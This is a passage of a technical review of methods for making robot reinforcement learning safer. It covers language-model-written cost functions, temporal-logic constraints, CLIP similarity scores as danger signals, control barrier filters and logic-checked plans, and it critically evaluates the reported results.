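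Neither function required knowledge of what is dangerous, because the prompt gave the limits of 0.3 m and 2.3415. The model converted radar readings into distances, picked the right entries from the observation and adjusted a threshold. Xue and colleagues say that a human expert could do the same, and that the advantage of a language model is less manual work. All ten attempts take about 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for training the policy.

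By default, the dynamics model predicts only one step ahead. In the braking example, one step from 0.20 m brings the robot to about 0.15 m, which is outside the margin, so the predicted step is classed as safe. The value function can still learn that danger is unavoidable from the starting state, but only if the recordings include states closer to the hazard through which the danger can be passed back. If people always stopped the robot at 0.20 m, PROCO with its default setting would miss this danger. A three-step rollout would detect it if the predictions were accurate enough.

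### What "over 400%" measures

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In 12 of them, a simple robot moves among hazards, and in the other five, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. They removed the unsafe data from the recordings, except for 100 samples per task that they used to check the cost functions. They then added PROCO to three existing methods, LSPC, CAPS and FISOR, which were designed to learn safe policies from recordings that include accidents.

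Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 is the highest. Costs are divided by 10, and a result of 1 or less counts as safe. A robot can therefore incur a cost of 10 in an episode and still be counted as safe, although the stated aim is no violations.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks that count as safe | Claimed safety improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
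| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 | |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 | 555% |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 | 427% |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 | 1,011% |

Average cost fell by 79% for LSPC, 86% for CAPS and 94% for FISOR. These reductions are easier to interpret than the paper's claimed improvement of "over 400%", which refers to the last column, a measure the paper does not define. The measure cannot be a percentage reduction in cost, since cost cannot fall by more than 100%. It isn't the ratio of the average costs either, because these fell by factors of 4.9 for LSPC, 7.2 for CAPS and 17.8 for FISOR. Those factors would rank CAPS above LSPC, but the claimed figures rank it below.

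The reductions are large, but reward also fell sharply, from an average of 0.50 to 0.14 with FISOR. In 7 of the 15 tasks that count as safe, the robot's reward was below 0.10, little better than the worst recording. A robot that hardly moves will seldom hit anything, but that doesn't fully explain the reductions, because in the running tasks the four-legged robot earned 0.52 and the simulated cheetah 0.48, both with zero cost.

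Xue and colleagues also prove that, whatever the errors in the dynamics model, adding PROCO cannot change the assessment of a recorded state from doomed to safe. They conclude that PROCO will not make a policy less safe by causing it to underestimate danger. In their experiments, however, some policies did become less safe. Adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 2.19 to 5.86 on the hopping robot and from 0 to 2.08 on the two-legged walker, and it raised the cost of CAPS on the walker from 0.39 to 2.83. The proof does not cover how a policy turns the values into movements.

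PROCO remained useful when the recordings contained some accidents. With 10% of the unsafe data restored, FISOR's average cost was about 7, and with PROCO it was about 0.75. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still lowered the cost but also lowered the reward, which the researchers call a trade-off.

### Which parts of PROCO do the work?

The researchers removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, with FISOR as the underlying method.

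| Version | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR alone | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No imagined accidents | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recordings not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No tests or rewriting of the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| No noise in the imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Two imagined steps instead of one | 0.07 | 0.87 |
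| Five imagined steps instead of one | 0.15 | 4.41 |

Relabelling the recordings with the cost function, without adding any imagined accidents, reduced the cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is over 90% of the total reduction. The recordings evidently contain many states close to hazards, and FISOR can learn from these as examples of danger once they are labelled unsafe. Adding the imagined accidents halved the remaining cost.

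Imagining five steps ahead raised the cost to 4.41, nearly all of it in the navigation tasks, where the robot's surroundings are hard to predict. Longer rollouts did not hurt in the speed tasks, where the dynamics model was more accurate. Navigation therefore needs a margin, because such short rollouts could not find any danger without one.

The choice of language model mattered less than the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average cost of 0.61, almost the same as o4-mini, and DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97. Allowing one rewrite lowered the cost only from 1.45 to 1.35, but allowing five lowered it to 0.90. The smaller differences are uncertain because results on single tasks varied widely between training runs.

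PROCO has limits that matter for a household robot. Its cost function can use only quantities that are in the observation or can be derived from it. The method also does not work from camera images. Xue and colleagues judge that vision-language models cannot yet write accurate cost functions for images, and that asking one about every recorded frame would take too many resources. Scoring each image against a written description of danger takes fewer resources, but it also has problems.

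### Rules about the order of events

PROCO's function looks at one observation at a time, which is not enough for every rule. Take the rule that a gripper must not touch an electrical socket once it has been splashed. If the robot's sensors cannot tell a wet gripper from a dry one, the robot has to remember the splash. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express this:

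$$G\,\bigl(\text{splash} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{socket}\bigr)$$

$G$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the formula means that if there is ever a splash, the gripper never touches a socket from then on. Other operators stand for "eventually", "next" and "until".

PPO-LTL, the method in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), converts such formulas into costs. A program first compiles each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states. The automaton for the gripper starts in a state called "dry" and moves to "wet" at the first splash. Touching a socket counts as a violation only in the "wet" state. At every step, the program checks which events have occurred and updates the automaton. Each violation produces a cost equal to the weight of the rule. The method adds up the costs of all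 the rules and uses the total to update a Lagrange multiplier. The same kind of automaton can also monitor a robot at run time.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the formulas and set the weights themselves, without a language model. They mention the British Highway Code as an example of text that is hard to turn into ordinary constraints, but a person still has to translate it.

The evidence that the method improves safety is mixed. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the rules included limits on collisions, leaving the track and crossing lane markings. The collision rate fell from 0.262 with plain PPO to 0.143 with a strict version of PPO-LTL, but the spread over three training runs was about 0.11 for each, nearly as large as the difference. The paper also reports 154.3 collisions for the strict version and 8.0 for plain PPO, and does not explain the contradiction. A looser version had a collision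 rate of 0.170 with 10 collisions, and completed 23.6% of its route, compared with 1.3% for plain PPO.

It is also unclear how much the temporal logic contributed. A variant without it, which had only a rule against collisions, completed 26.9% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193, though its results varied even more between runs. In ZonesEnv, where a simulated robot visits coloured zones in a set order, both versions of PPO-LTL hit walls slightly more often than plain PPO (4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7%).

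### Translating known hazards and finding new ones

A language model can translate a user's safety instructions into rules. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-SOARL, a system that does this for an agent with skills it has already learned. In one example, an agent that can deliver coffee in an office without bumping into plants moves to an office that also has printers. The user tells it to avoid plants and printers, and a language model turns the sentence into executable rules, which the system checks while the agent acts. The agent can keep its delivery skill instead of learning the new office from scratch. Yao and colleagues report better compliance with constraints in a simulated office and in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

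The user still had to notice the printers, and the other studies also relied on people to identify the hazards. Yang and colleagues told their workers which object to write a rule about, Lou and colleagues gave the agent a rule in every episode, and Xue and colleagues put the limits in the prompt. Using a language model to interpret rules that people supply is valuable where people know the hazards but cannot program, or where the rules change often. It does little for a designer who never thought of a hazard, such as water near a laptop.

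Language models have described hazards that nobody had described to them, in work that aimed to test or instruct other models, not to train a robot. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote hazards for DESPITE, whose danger conditions closely resemble a cost function, and a vision-language model wrote them for ASIMOV's generated rules. A designer could use either procedure to draft a list of cost functions for a household robot.

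People would have to review such a list, as they did the DESPITE tasks, or a robot trained on it would learn to follow the bad rules along with the good ones.

PROCO's tests could not replace the reviewers. Suppose a language model adds a rule against carrying water over laptops to a cost function that otherwise covers only collisions. If all the recorded accidents are collisions, the function catches every one with or without the new rule. The safe recordings don't help either, because the people who made them steered around the laptop and the rule flags almost none of the data. A mistaken rule against carrying water over baking trays would flag many harmless recordings, since nobody avoids a baking tray. Those false alarms could even help the function flag the required 10% of safe data.

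## Do image-and-text similarity scores detect danger?

If nobody has written a penalty for spilling water, a program might derive one from the robot's camera images. It could compare each frame with a caption such as "a cup is about to spill on a laptop" and treat a close match as a warning. CLIP can make this comparison in a few milliseconds without further training. Researchers have tried such similarity scores mainly in driving simulators, where some of the cars trained with them had fewer accidents. But two researchers examined the scores and found that they mostly reflected things other than the approaching hazard.

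### From a picture to a reward

CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into embeddings of the same length. It is trained on images and captions to bring the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and push those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, the same measure Lou and colleagues used to compare two sentences.

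*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes this similarity as the usual way to define a reward from a VLM. A designer can weight it and add it to the task reward. Because this bonus is not potential-based, it can change which policy is optimal.

No single picture represents safe driving, so *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two captions: "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score is half the image's similarity to the first caption minus half its similarity to the second. A program rescales the score to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the car's top speed to get a target speed. The reward is highest when the car drives at that speed, in the middle of its lane and in line with the road. CLIP therefore affects only the target speed, and the rest of the reward comes from vehicle measurements.

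Huang and colleagues report that their method had a 10.5% lower collision rate and completed 104.6% more routes than earlier methods in the driving simulator CARLA. Each figure matches a comparison with a different method. At the end of training, their car collided in 68% of episodes, compared with 76% for a method in which a language model wrote the reward. It completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with 2.15 for a method that combined CLIP with a reward for speed.

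Four methods in the same experiments relied on CLIP alone. Their collision rates were only 9.5% to 29%, but their cars averaged less than 0.5 km/h. One of them, LORD, rewards the car for avoiding scenes that resemble a collision. When the researchers added a reward for speed, the car drove at 18.1 km/h and its collision rate rose from 9.5% to 92%. A low collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the car also covers some distance.

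### Adding CLIP to constrained learning

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, combined CLIP with a Lagrange multiplier in a method called VLM-Safe-RL. They wrote four captions for good driving and four for danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The policy drives from a list of measurements and never receives the images, which affect only its training:

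1. A frozen CLIP model scores a frame, in most of the experiments every fourth one. A program averages the similarities to the safe captions ($u^+$) and to the danger captions ($u^-$), then rescales each average to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^+ + 1}{2}, \qquad c^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^- + 1}{2}$$

2. A gate $\kappa$ measures how much better the frame fits one group than the other, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function:

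$$\kappa = \bigl|\,2\,\sigma\bigl(100\,(u^+ - u^-)\bigr) - 1\,\bigr|$$

3. The reward becomes $r + 0.1\,\kappa\,r^{\text{vlm}}$.
4. After every 20,000 steps, the algorithm updates the multiplier using the overspending plus a small term from the average danger score $\bar c^{\text{vlm}}$:

$$g = (J_C - d) + 0.01\,\bigl(\bar c^{\text{vlm}} - 0.5\bigr)$$

The environment's own cost, which counts steps with a collision or similar violation, is unchanged. The absolute value in step 2 is odd because a frame that clearly matches the danger captions also opens the gate.

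Tetteh and Fleming trained the same algorithm with and without CLIP in two environments, MetaDrive and Bullet, usually for a million steps. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with three levels of increasingly dense traffic and larger maps. In Bullet, a car has to reach a goal while avoiding puddles and a moving box. The cost budget was 25 per episode, and they counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. They tested each trained policy on 50 episodes in MetaDrive and 200 in Bullet.

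| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP (%) | Catastrophes with CLIP (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0 | 32.7 | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0 | 28.0 | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6 | 19.4 | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2 | 12.7 | −0.5 (−3.1 to 1.9) |

CLIP reduced catastrophes only on Hard, where nine of the ten random seeds had a lower rate with it. On Easy, all three seeds did worse with it, and the researchers have not identified why. The MetaDrive tests also used scenarios from the same pool as the training, so they don't show how the cars would do on new roads.

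The size of the improvement on Hard is uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of five policies with the same settings, and their catastrophe rate was 27.6%, only 4 points below the rate without CLIP. On the four seeds that the two sets shared, their rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the first set's improvement.

Some of the cars may also have avoided accidents by hardly driving. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a very low return, most of them from two training runs. Without CLIP, the figure was 5.2%. Excluding these episodes would cut the difference in catastrophe rates by about half, to 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without it. This correction is rough because it removes only episodes that were safe by definition.

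### Why the danger score hardly affects the multiplier

The danger score was supposed to make training stricter when the images looked dangerous. On a simulated racetrack called FormulaOne, its average was 0.624, so it contributed

$$0.01 \times (0.624 - 0.5) = 0.00124$$

to $g$. Across 189 training runs, the gap between actual cost and budget had a median size of 15.2, about 12,000 times as large. The score lies between 0 and 1, so its contribution could never exceed 0.005.

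The algorithm also rescales each update by the size of recent ones, so a tiny term matters mainly if it reverses an update's direction. In 8,572 updates, the term never reversed the direction set by a nonzero gap. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without the term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run, compared with typical final values of around 1 on the racetrack.

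A larger weight would affect training but wouldn't provide a warning. At a weight of 100, the same average would add 12.4 to $g$, and training would settle at a cost of about 12.6 instead of 25. A designer could get the same result by lowering the budget. Averaging over 20,000 steps also discards the order of events, so a high score just before a crash has the same effect on the update as one long afterwards. The timing would be lost even if the scores came from a perfect collision detector.

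The score barely varied. Over nearly 180,000 steps on the racetrack, its standard deviation was 0.0065, and it never fell below 0.594. The term therefore pushed the multiplier slightly upwards whatever the camera showed.

That leaves the reward bonus as the likely cause of the improvement on Hard, but the bonus was also nearly constant. In sample videos from Hard, the gate's median was between 0.90 and 0.98. With a typical safe score of 0.62, the car earned a bonus of about 0.06 at almost every step. If an episode ends when the car arrives, the car earns more total bonus by arriving later, which might explain some of the low-return episodes.

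### What changes before a crash?

The danger score works as a warning only if it rises before contact. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on the racetrack by comparing frames from the 40 steps (1.6 seconds) before a contact with other frames. They calculated how often a randomly chosen frame from before a contact scored higher than one of the others, which would be 50% by chance. The estimates for the danger score ranged from 20% to 46%, so it tended to be lower before a contact.

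A drop can also be informative. In a follow-up audit, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined the margin $u^+ - u^-$, which should fall when a frame looks more dangerous. They recorded 180 episodes from three policies trained without CLIP, so the cars could not have learned to influence the score. The episodes contained 130 contacts that followed at least 20 contact-free steps. The gate, which normally rises and falls with the margin on this track, dropped about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact. It still dropped when they compared only frames with hazards at similar distances and directions.

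The score therefore contained some warning, but that warning may not have come from the barrier ahead. All eight captions describe a car in a racing scene. When a car veers off course, less of the track is in view, so the image resembles that scene less. The car is also more likely to crash, even if no barrier is visible yet.

The distance to the hazard helps separate the two explanations. If CLIP were detecting barriers, the drop should be largest when one is close. Instead, the drop was 0.34 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was close, with an interval that includes zero, and 1.37 when the nearest hazard was far away. The drop was also larger when nothing lay ahead of the car, but that estimate comes from only eight episodes. The researchers didn't test these differences formally, and the estimate for close hazards changed with the choice of comparison frames.

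They also rewrote the safe captions and scored the same frames again.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | "centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 (−0.87 to −0.19) |
| Safe captions, negated | "not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 (−0.84 to −0.17) |
| Original danger captions | "about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) |
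| Absurd captions | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (−0.73 to 0.00) |
| Unrelated captions | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 (0.03 to 0.86) |

Negating the safe captions made almost no difference. Within an episode, the scores for the original and negated versions had an average correlation of 0.95. The absurd captions also produced a drop of similar size, although its interval just includes zero. The score rose only for captions about something other than a racecar. CLIP's scores evidently depended on the scene described in a caption, and much less on what was said about that scene.

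Negation would therefore be as serious a problem for the cup-carrying robot here as with Lou and colleagues' sentence embeddings. A frame from the detour that shows both the cup and the laptop might match a warning about them as closely as a frame from the keyboard route does, so the robot would get a false alarm for taking the safer route.

Another test removed the distinction between safe and dangerous altogether. Across nine policies, the average similarity to all eight captions dropped by 73% as much before contact as the margin did. This doesn't mean that 73% of the margin consists of what the captions share. If each caption's embedding is a common part $\bar t$ plus an individual part $\delta_i$, then $\bar t$ cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's:

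$$(\bar t + \bar\delta_{\text{safe}}) - (\bar t + \bar\delta_{\text{danger}}) = \bar\delta_{\text{safe}} - \bar\delta_{\text{danger}}$$

It means that a score with no concept of danger would have given a warning nearly three-quarters as strong.

The distinction between safe and dangerous captions contributed to the drop in the margin. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the original division produced the third-largest drop, but the two divisions with larger drops mixed safe captions with dangerous ones. The margin also fell more than two simple image measures that use no text, the variation between pixels and the density of edges, but with three policies the evidence was too weak to establish a real difference.

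### The camera changes the answer

Tetteh and Fleming then rendered the same moments from four cameras, which changed only the picture and not the car's movements or contacts. They repeated the test in two other simulated tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, with captions written for each task. The table shows the change in the gate before contact, in standard deviations. An asterisk means the interval excludes zero.

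| Task | Driver's view | Chase camera | Overhead, near | Overhead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.447* | −0.140 | −0.080 | −0.049 |
| CarButton1 | −0.217* | −0.149* | −0.223* | −0.121 |
| PointGoal1 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.580* | −0.362* |

The driver's view did not work best everywhere, although the researchers had predicted it would. They suspected that the overhead view worked in PointGoal1 because the hazards there are flat discs, which are hard to see from the side. But when they made the discs taller without changing the car's movements, the overhead view's advantage did not clearly shrink. A designer therefore can't assume that a camera position that works for one task will work for another.

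In MetaDrive, CLIP scores an overhead view. The audit covered 416 contacts and found no clear change in the score at any point before or after them. Yet MetaDrive is the simulator where CLIP had reduced catastrophes on the hardest level.

### Replacing the score with a constant

If the score contained no detectable warning in MetaDrive, the cars might have done just as well without it. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies on Hard with the gate fixed at 0.850, its average in earlier recordings. In another version, the gate replayed values from a different episode, so it varied realistically but was unrelated to the current road. They tested every policy on 200 episodes.

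| Gate | Training runs | Catastrophes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1 |
| Real values | 10 | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.850 | 15 | 17.6 |
| Values from another episode | 15 | 21.0 |

The fixed gate reduced catastrophes by 10.6 points compared with no bonus ($p = 0.036$). The experiment could reliably detect only effects of 13.3 points or more, so the size of this reduction is uncertain. The fixed and real gates differed by 1.6 points ($p = 0.71$), which is not evidence that either is better, but doesn't prove that they are equally good. The result for borrowed values could also be due to chance.

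The control may not have removed all visual information, because the bonus formula multiplies the gate by the similarity to the safe captions, and that similarity could still vary with the frame. But the gate was the part meant to reflect how clearly a frame looked safe or dangerous, and holding it constant did not noticeably worsen the results.

A safer policy is therefore not evidence that its training signal detected danger. The bonus may have helped by changing the scale of the reward or by making the car more passive, and neither requires CLIP to recognise a hazard. The same doubt applies to any method supported mainly by a lower accident rate. In Huang and colleagues' method, for example, the rewards for lane position and heading could account for much of the gain.

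This matters to a designer even if the policy is safer, because a signal that works for an unknown reason may stop working when the camera, the captions or the task changes. A designer can check the signal without training a policy by recording a robot that never receives the score, seeing whether the score changes before accidents, and then repeating the test with negated captions.

### Do other models do better?

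All of these tests ran in simulators, and most used a small, frozen version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. This version hardly distinguishes the safe captions from the danger captions. Their average embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.962, so almost any change in the image moves both scores together. A larger version, ViT-L/14, separates them somewhat better, with a similarity of 0.913. With the same captions and frames, its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact, and the result held in all 200 repetitions with different comparison frames.

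The rise is in the right direction, but the researchers did not repeat the tests with rewritten captions on the larger model, so that model may also have been responding to the scene. Better captions can also help. The small model's danger score rose by 0.39 when the researchers replaced the eight captions with "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision".

Tetteh and Fleming tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative VLM, which answers questions in words and might be expected to interpret captions better than a similarity model. They asked it whether each frame showed what a caption described, and used its probability of answering yes to compute a danger score. With the eight original captions, the score rose by 0.29 before contact, and the rise was clear in 72% of repetitions, compared with 51% for the two short descriptions. This is weak evidence that the model detected the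 danger, but Qwen2-VL-7B is a small model from 2024, far behind current ones. It took about 110 milliseconds per frame, compared with 7 for the small CLIP model.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes fuller use of a generative model. The model receives a front-camera image and the car's speed, explains its reasoning and rates the scene from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal). It rates recorded driving, so the car never has to wait for an answer. A second network learns to predict what will happen next and how safe it will be, and the policy trains on these predictions. When the rating is low, the reward has less influence on the policy. The paper's example is a stopped school bus with children crossing, where a car should brake before any collision has produced a cost.

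The reported simulation results show improved safety and a better balance between safety and performance than other methods, including when traffic density changed. These results favour generative ratings, but a lower accident rate does not establish whether the ratings caused the improvement. ShieldVLA, a method for VLA models, also uses a VLM's scores, but these are based on a written rubric.

The video test by Jindal and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which an injury could be prevented, and its estimates were often close. This suggests that a generative model can sometimes predict harm, although it would be useful here too to compare its estimates with a constant guess.

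Another option is to fine-tune the VLM. Tetteh and Fleming point to earlier work in which VLMs learned to detect whether a robot had completed its task after further training on examples from the same setting. Yang and colleagues likewise trained their rule interpreter against the true cost, which tied its output to actual violations. But a hazard detector trained this way needs examples of the hazard, and a frozen model was appealing because nobody would have to collect them.

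## How can a language model's rules stop an unsafe action at run time?

Rewards, priors and training penalties can make a robot less likely to carry water over a laptop, but they cannot stop it from doing so on a particular trip. A safety filter can, because it checks each action before the motors carry it out. It works from the robot's first movement and with any policy. A language model can write the filter's rules in advance or judge the actions itself. Researchers have proved guarantees only where a mathematical or logical procedure does the checking, and those guarantees cover only the rules given to that procedure.

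### How a barrier slows the cup

Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is zero or positive where the state $x$ is safe and negative where it is not. The filter picks the action $u$ nearest to the policy's choice that satisfies a condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Suppose the cup must stay at least 0.15 m from the laptop, and $x$ is the distance between them. Then $h = x - 0.15$. If the action $u$ is the cup's velocity, with negative values towards the laptop, then $\dot h = u$.

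At $x = 0.25$ m, $h$ is 0.10 m. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the condition becomes $u \ge -0.2$ m/s. The filter would therefore change a policy command of −0.5 m/s to −0.2 m/s but leave a command of −0.1 m/s unchanged.

| Distance from laptop (m) | $h$ (m) | Fastest permitted approach (m/s) | Result of commanding −0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
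| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy keeps commanding −0.5 m/s from 0.25 m, $h$ shrinks as $0.10\,e^{-2t}$. The cup is 1.4 cm from the boundary after one second and 0.2 cm after two, but never crosses it. More generally, a robot that starts with $h \ge 0$ and always satisfies the condition keeps $h \ge 0$.

This proof assumes that the filter has accurate positions for the cup and the laptop, and that the arm moves at the commanded velocity. An arm that can brake at only 0.4 m/s² needs 0.31 m to stop from 0.5 m/s. The filter first intervenes when 0.25 m remains, so this arm would enter the forbidden zone. The designer would have to choose a smaller $\alpha$ or a barrier that depends on speed, as the feasible value function does.

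The filter also doesn't plan a path around the laptop, so if the policy steers straight at the laptop, the cup stops just short of the boundary and never reaches the far side of the desk. If the policy steers at an angle, the filter removes only the part of the motion that approaches the laptop too fast, and the rest may carry the cup around it.

### From camera images to barriers

A person chose the 0.15 m limit in this example and knew that it should apply to laptops. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, had a language model make the second judgement, and their opening example is also a cup of water above a laptop. Their system works as follows:

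1. A camera that measures depth takes about 50 to 200 images of the scene. A program separates the objects and combines the views into a 3D map, with a cloud of points for each object.
2. CLIP compares each object with a list of categories and gives it the best-fitting label. Here CLIP only has to name objects, and it doesn't judge danger.
3. GPT-4o receives the name of the held object and answers separate questions about the scene. For each object and each of 12 spatial relations, such as above, under and around, it says whether the combination is unsafe. It answers several times, and the majority decides. It also says whether the robot should be cautious near each object and whether it may rotate what it holds.
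4. A program turns each unsafe relation into a region of space. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points upwards, beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around them.
5. The filter treats the surface of this shape as a barrier and corrects the arm's commands 45 times a second.

The shapes are superquadrics, a family that runs from ellipsoids to rounded boxes. For an ellipsoid with half-widths $a$, $b$ and $c$, centred at the origin, the barrier is

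$$h(x,y,z) = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^2 - 1$$

which is negative inside and positive outside. Other exponents flatten the sides. If GPT-4o asks for caution, the filter permits only a slower approach. In the example above, halving $\alpha$ would limit the cup to 0.1 m/s at a distance of 0.25 m.

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o on more than 50 constraints. When they asked for the whole list at once, it missed 22% of the correct constraints, and 71% of those it gave were unnecessary. When they asked about each combination separately, it missed only 1%, but 40% were still unnecessary. They adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on this dataset, so it might do worse on new scenes. Asking separately also takes many questions. The most cluttered scene had 17 objects, which makes 204 questions about spatial relations before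 any repeats.

People steered a real robot arm's gripper by remote control through 40 trajectories with each version of the filter. In the scene with a laptop and books, the cup of water violated a constraint 59.4% of the time without a filter and 41.9% of the time with a filter that covered only collisions and the robot's own limits. With the semantic filter, Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations in any scene. But they counted violations of the constraints the system had generated, so the result shows that the filter enforced its rules, but not that the rules were complete.

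When run on policies already trained for five kitchen tasks, the filter also stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised can on a stove.

The guarantee does not cover tilting. A strict limit on rotation could conflict with the other constraints and leave the filter with no permitted action, so Brunke and colleagues instead used a penalty on rotation, which the filter balances against following the command. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the cup could still tip. The other constraints hold only if the labels and the map are right, the scene stays still and the shapes of the robot and the held object are known. For example, if CLIP labels a laptop as a tray, the filter may apply the rules for trays to the laptop.

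A person can sometimes supply a rule that the system lacks. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos et al., 2024) lets someone tell the robot what to avoid while it is working. A VLM uses the comment and the camera image to locate the area the person means, and the system adds that area to its constraints. The system then updates a worst-case value, similar to the feasible value function, starting from the old values to save time. The guarantee depends on the VLM finding the right area, and the person has to notice the danger early enough for the robot to avoid it.

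### Checking a plan with logic

A barrier suits rules about position, but a rule such as never touching a socket after a splash depends on earlier events. Safety Chip, a system from 2023, handles rules like this at run time. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Safety Chip translates written rules into the temporal logic that PPO-LTL uses to set training penalties, then monitors a language model's proposed actions and blocks any that would break a rule. Such a monitor can be exact only if the translation is right and the robot detects every relevant event. If the robot fails to notice the splash, for example, the monitor will let it touch the socket.

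*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, which uses rules that a language model helped to write. The team collected about 40 safety documents. For each topic, a search program found relevant passages, and Gemini 2.5 drafted a formal rule and cited the sentences that supported it. An expert then accepted, corrected or rejected the draft. Three experts approved 92 rules in two working days.

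The rules belong to an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. A rule against metal in a running microwave has this form:

$$\text{Unsafe} \equiv \text{Microwave} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasState}.\text{On} \sqcap \exists\,\text{contains}.\text{MetalObject}$$

Under this rule, a situation is unsafe if a microwave is on and contains a metal object. The rule covers any object that the robot recognises as metal, such as a fork or a pot, so nobody has to list them all.

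A language model proposes a plan, and a logical reasoner works out what each step would do to the scene. If the plan is safe, the robot may carry it out. If it breaks a rule, the model receives the chain of facts that led to the violation and tries again. If a fact is missing, such as what a bowl is made of, the system asks the user. Many planning programs assume that anything not stated is false, so they would treat the bowl as free of metal.

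In simulated household tasks, the planner alone carried out hazardous actions in 11.9% of its plans and completed 56.8% of tasks. With VIRF, it carried out no hazardous actions and completed 77.3%. When the reasoner rejected bad plans without explaining why, the planner still carried out no hazardous actions but refused 33.0% of the safe tasks, compared with 20.2% when it received explanations. A planner that received the diagnostic information without the full loop also carried out no hazardous actions, completed 76.8% of tasks and refused only 14.4% of the safe ones, so much of the benefit may come from the explanations rather than from repeated checking.

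The reasoner is complete, meaning it finds every violation that follows from the rules and the scene description, but both must be correct. In these tests, a person had checked every description by hand. VIRF's own camera pipeline was 76.3% accurate and took nearly three minutes per scene. When the researchers inserted contradictory or missing facts, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, VIRF always paused for clarification. But if the pipeline labeled a metal bowl as plastic, the error would create no contradiction for VIRF to detect.

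The result also depended heavily on which rules the reasoner had. VIRF combines rules from documents with handwritten rules. With only one source, the rate of hazardous actions was 1.0% or 11.0%, depending on which source remained, and 11.0% is barely better than no checking. Even with all the rules, a weaker planner had a rate of 1.3%. The researchers acknowledge that VIRF cannot protect against a risk that its rules don't cover. In their example, a system without a suitable rule would not flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe.

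### A library that can grow

Wu, Liu and colleagues built a system that can add missing safety rules to its own library. The library holds 93 rules in plain English, and a small neural network selects the ones that apply to a task and scene. GPT-5.5 plans with these rules, and a VLM called the Safety Inspector approves or rejects the plan. When the Safety Inspector rejects a plan, it lists the rules that should have applied, including new ones, and GPT-5.5 tries again. After three rejections, the robot calls for human help. New rules enter the library after another model has reviewed them.

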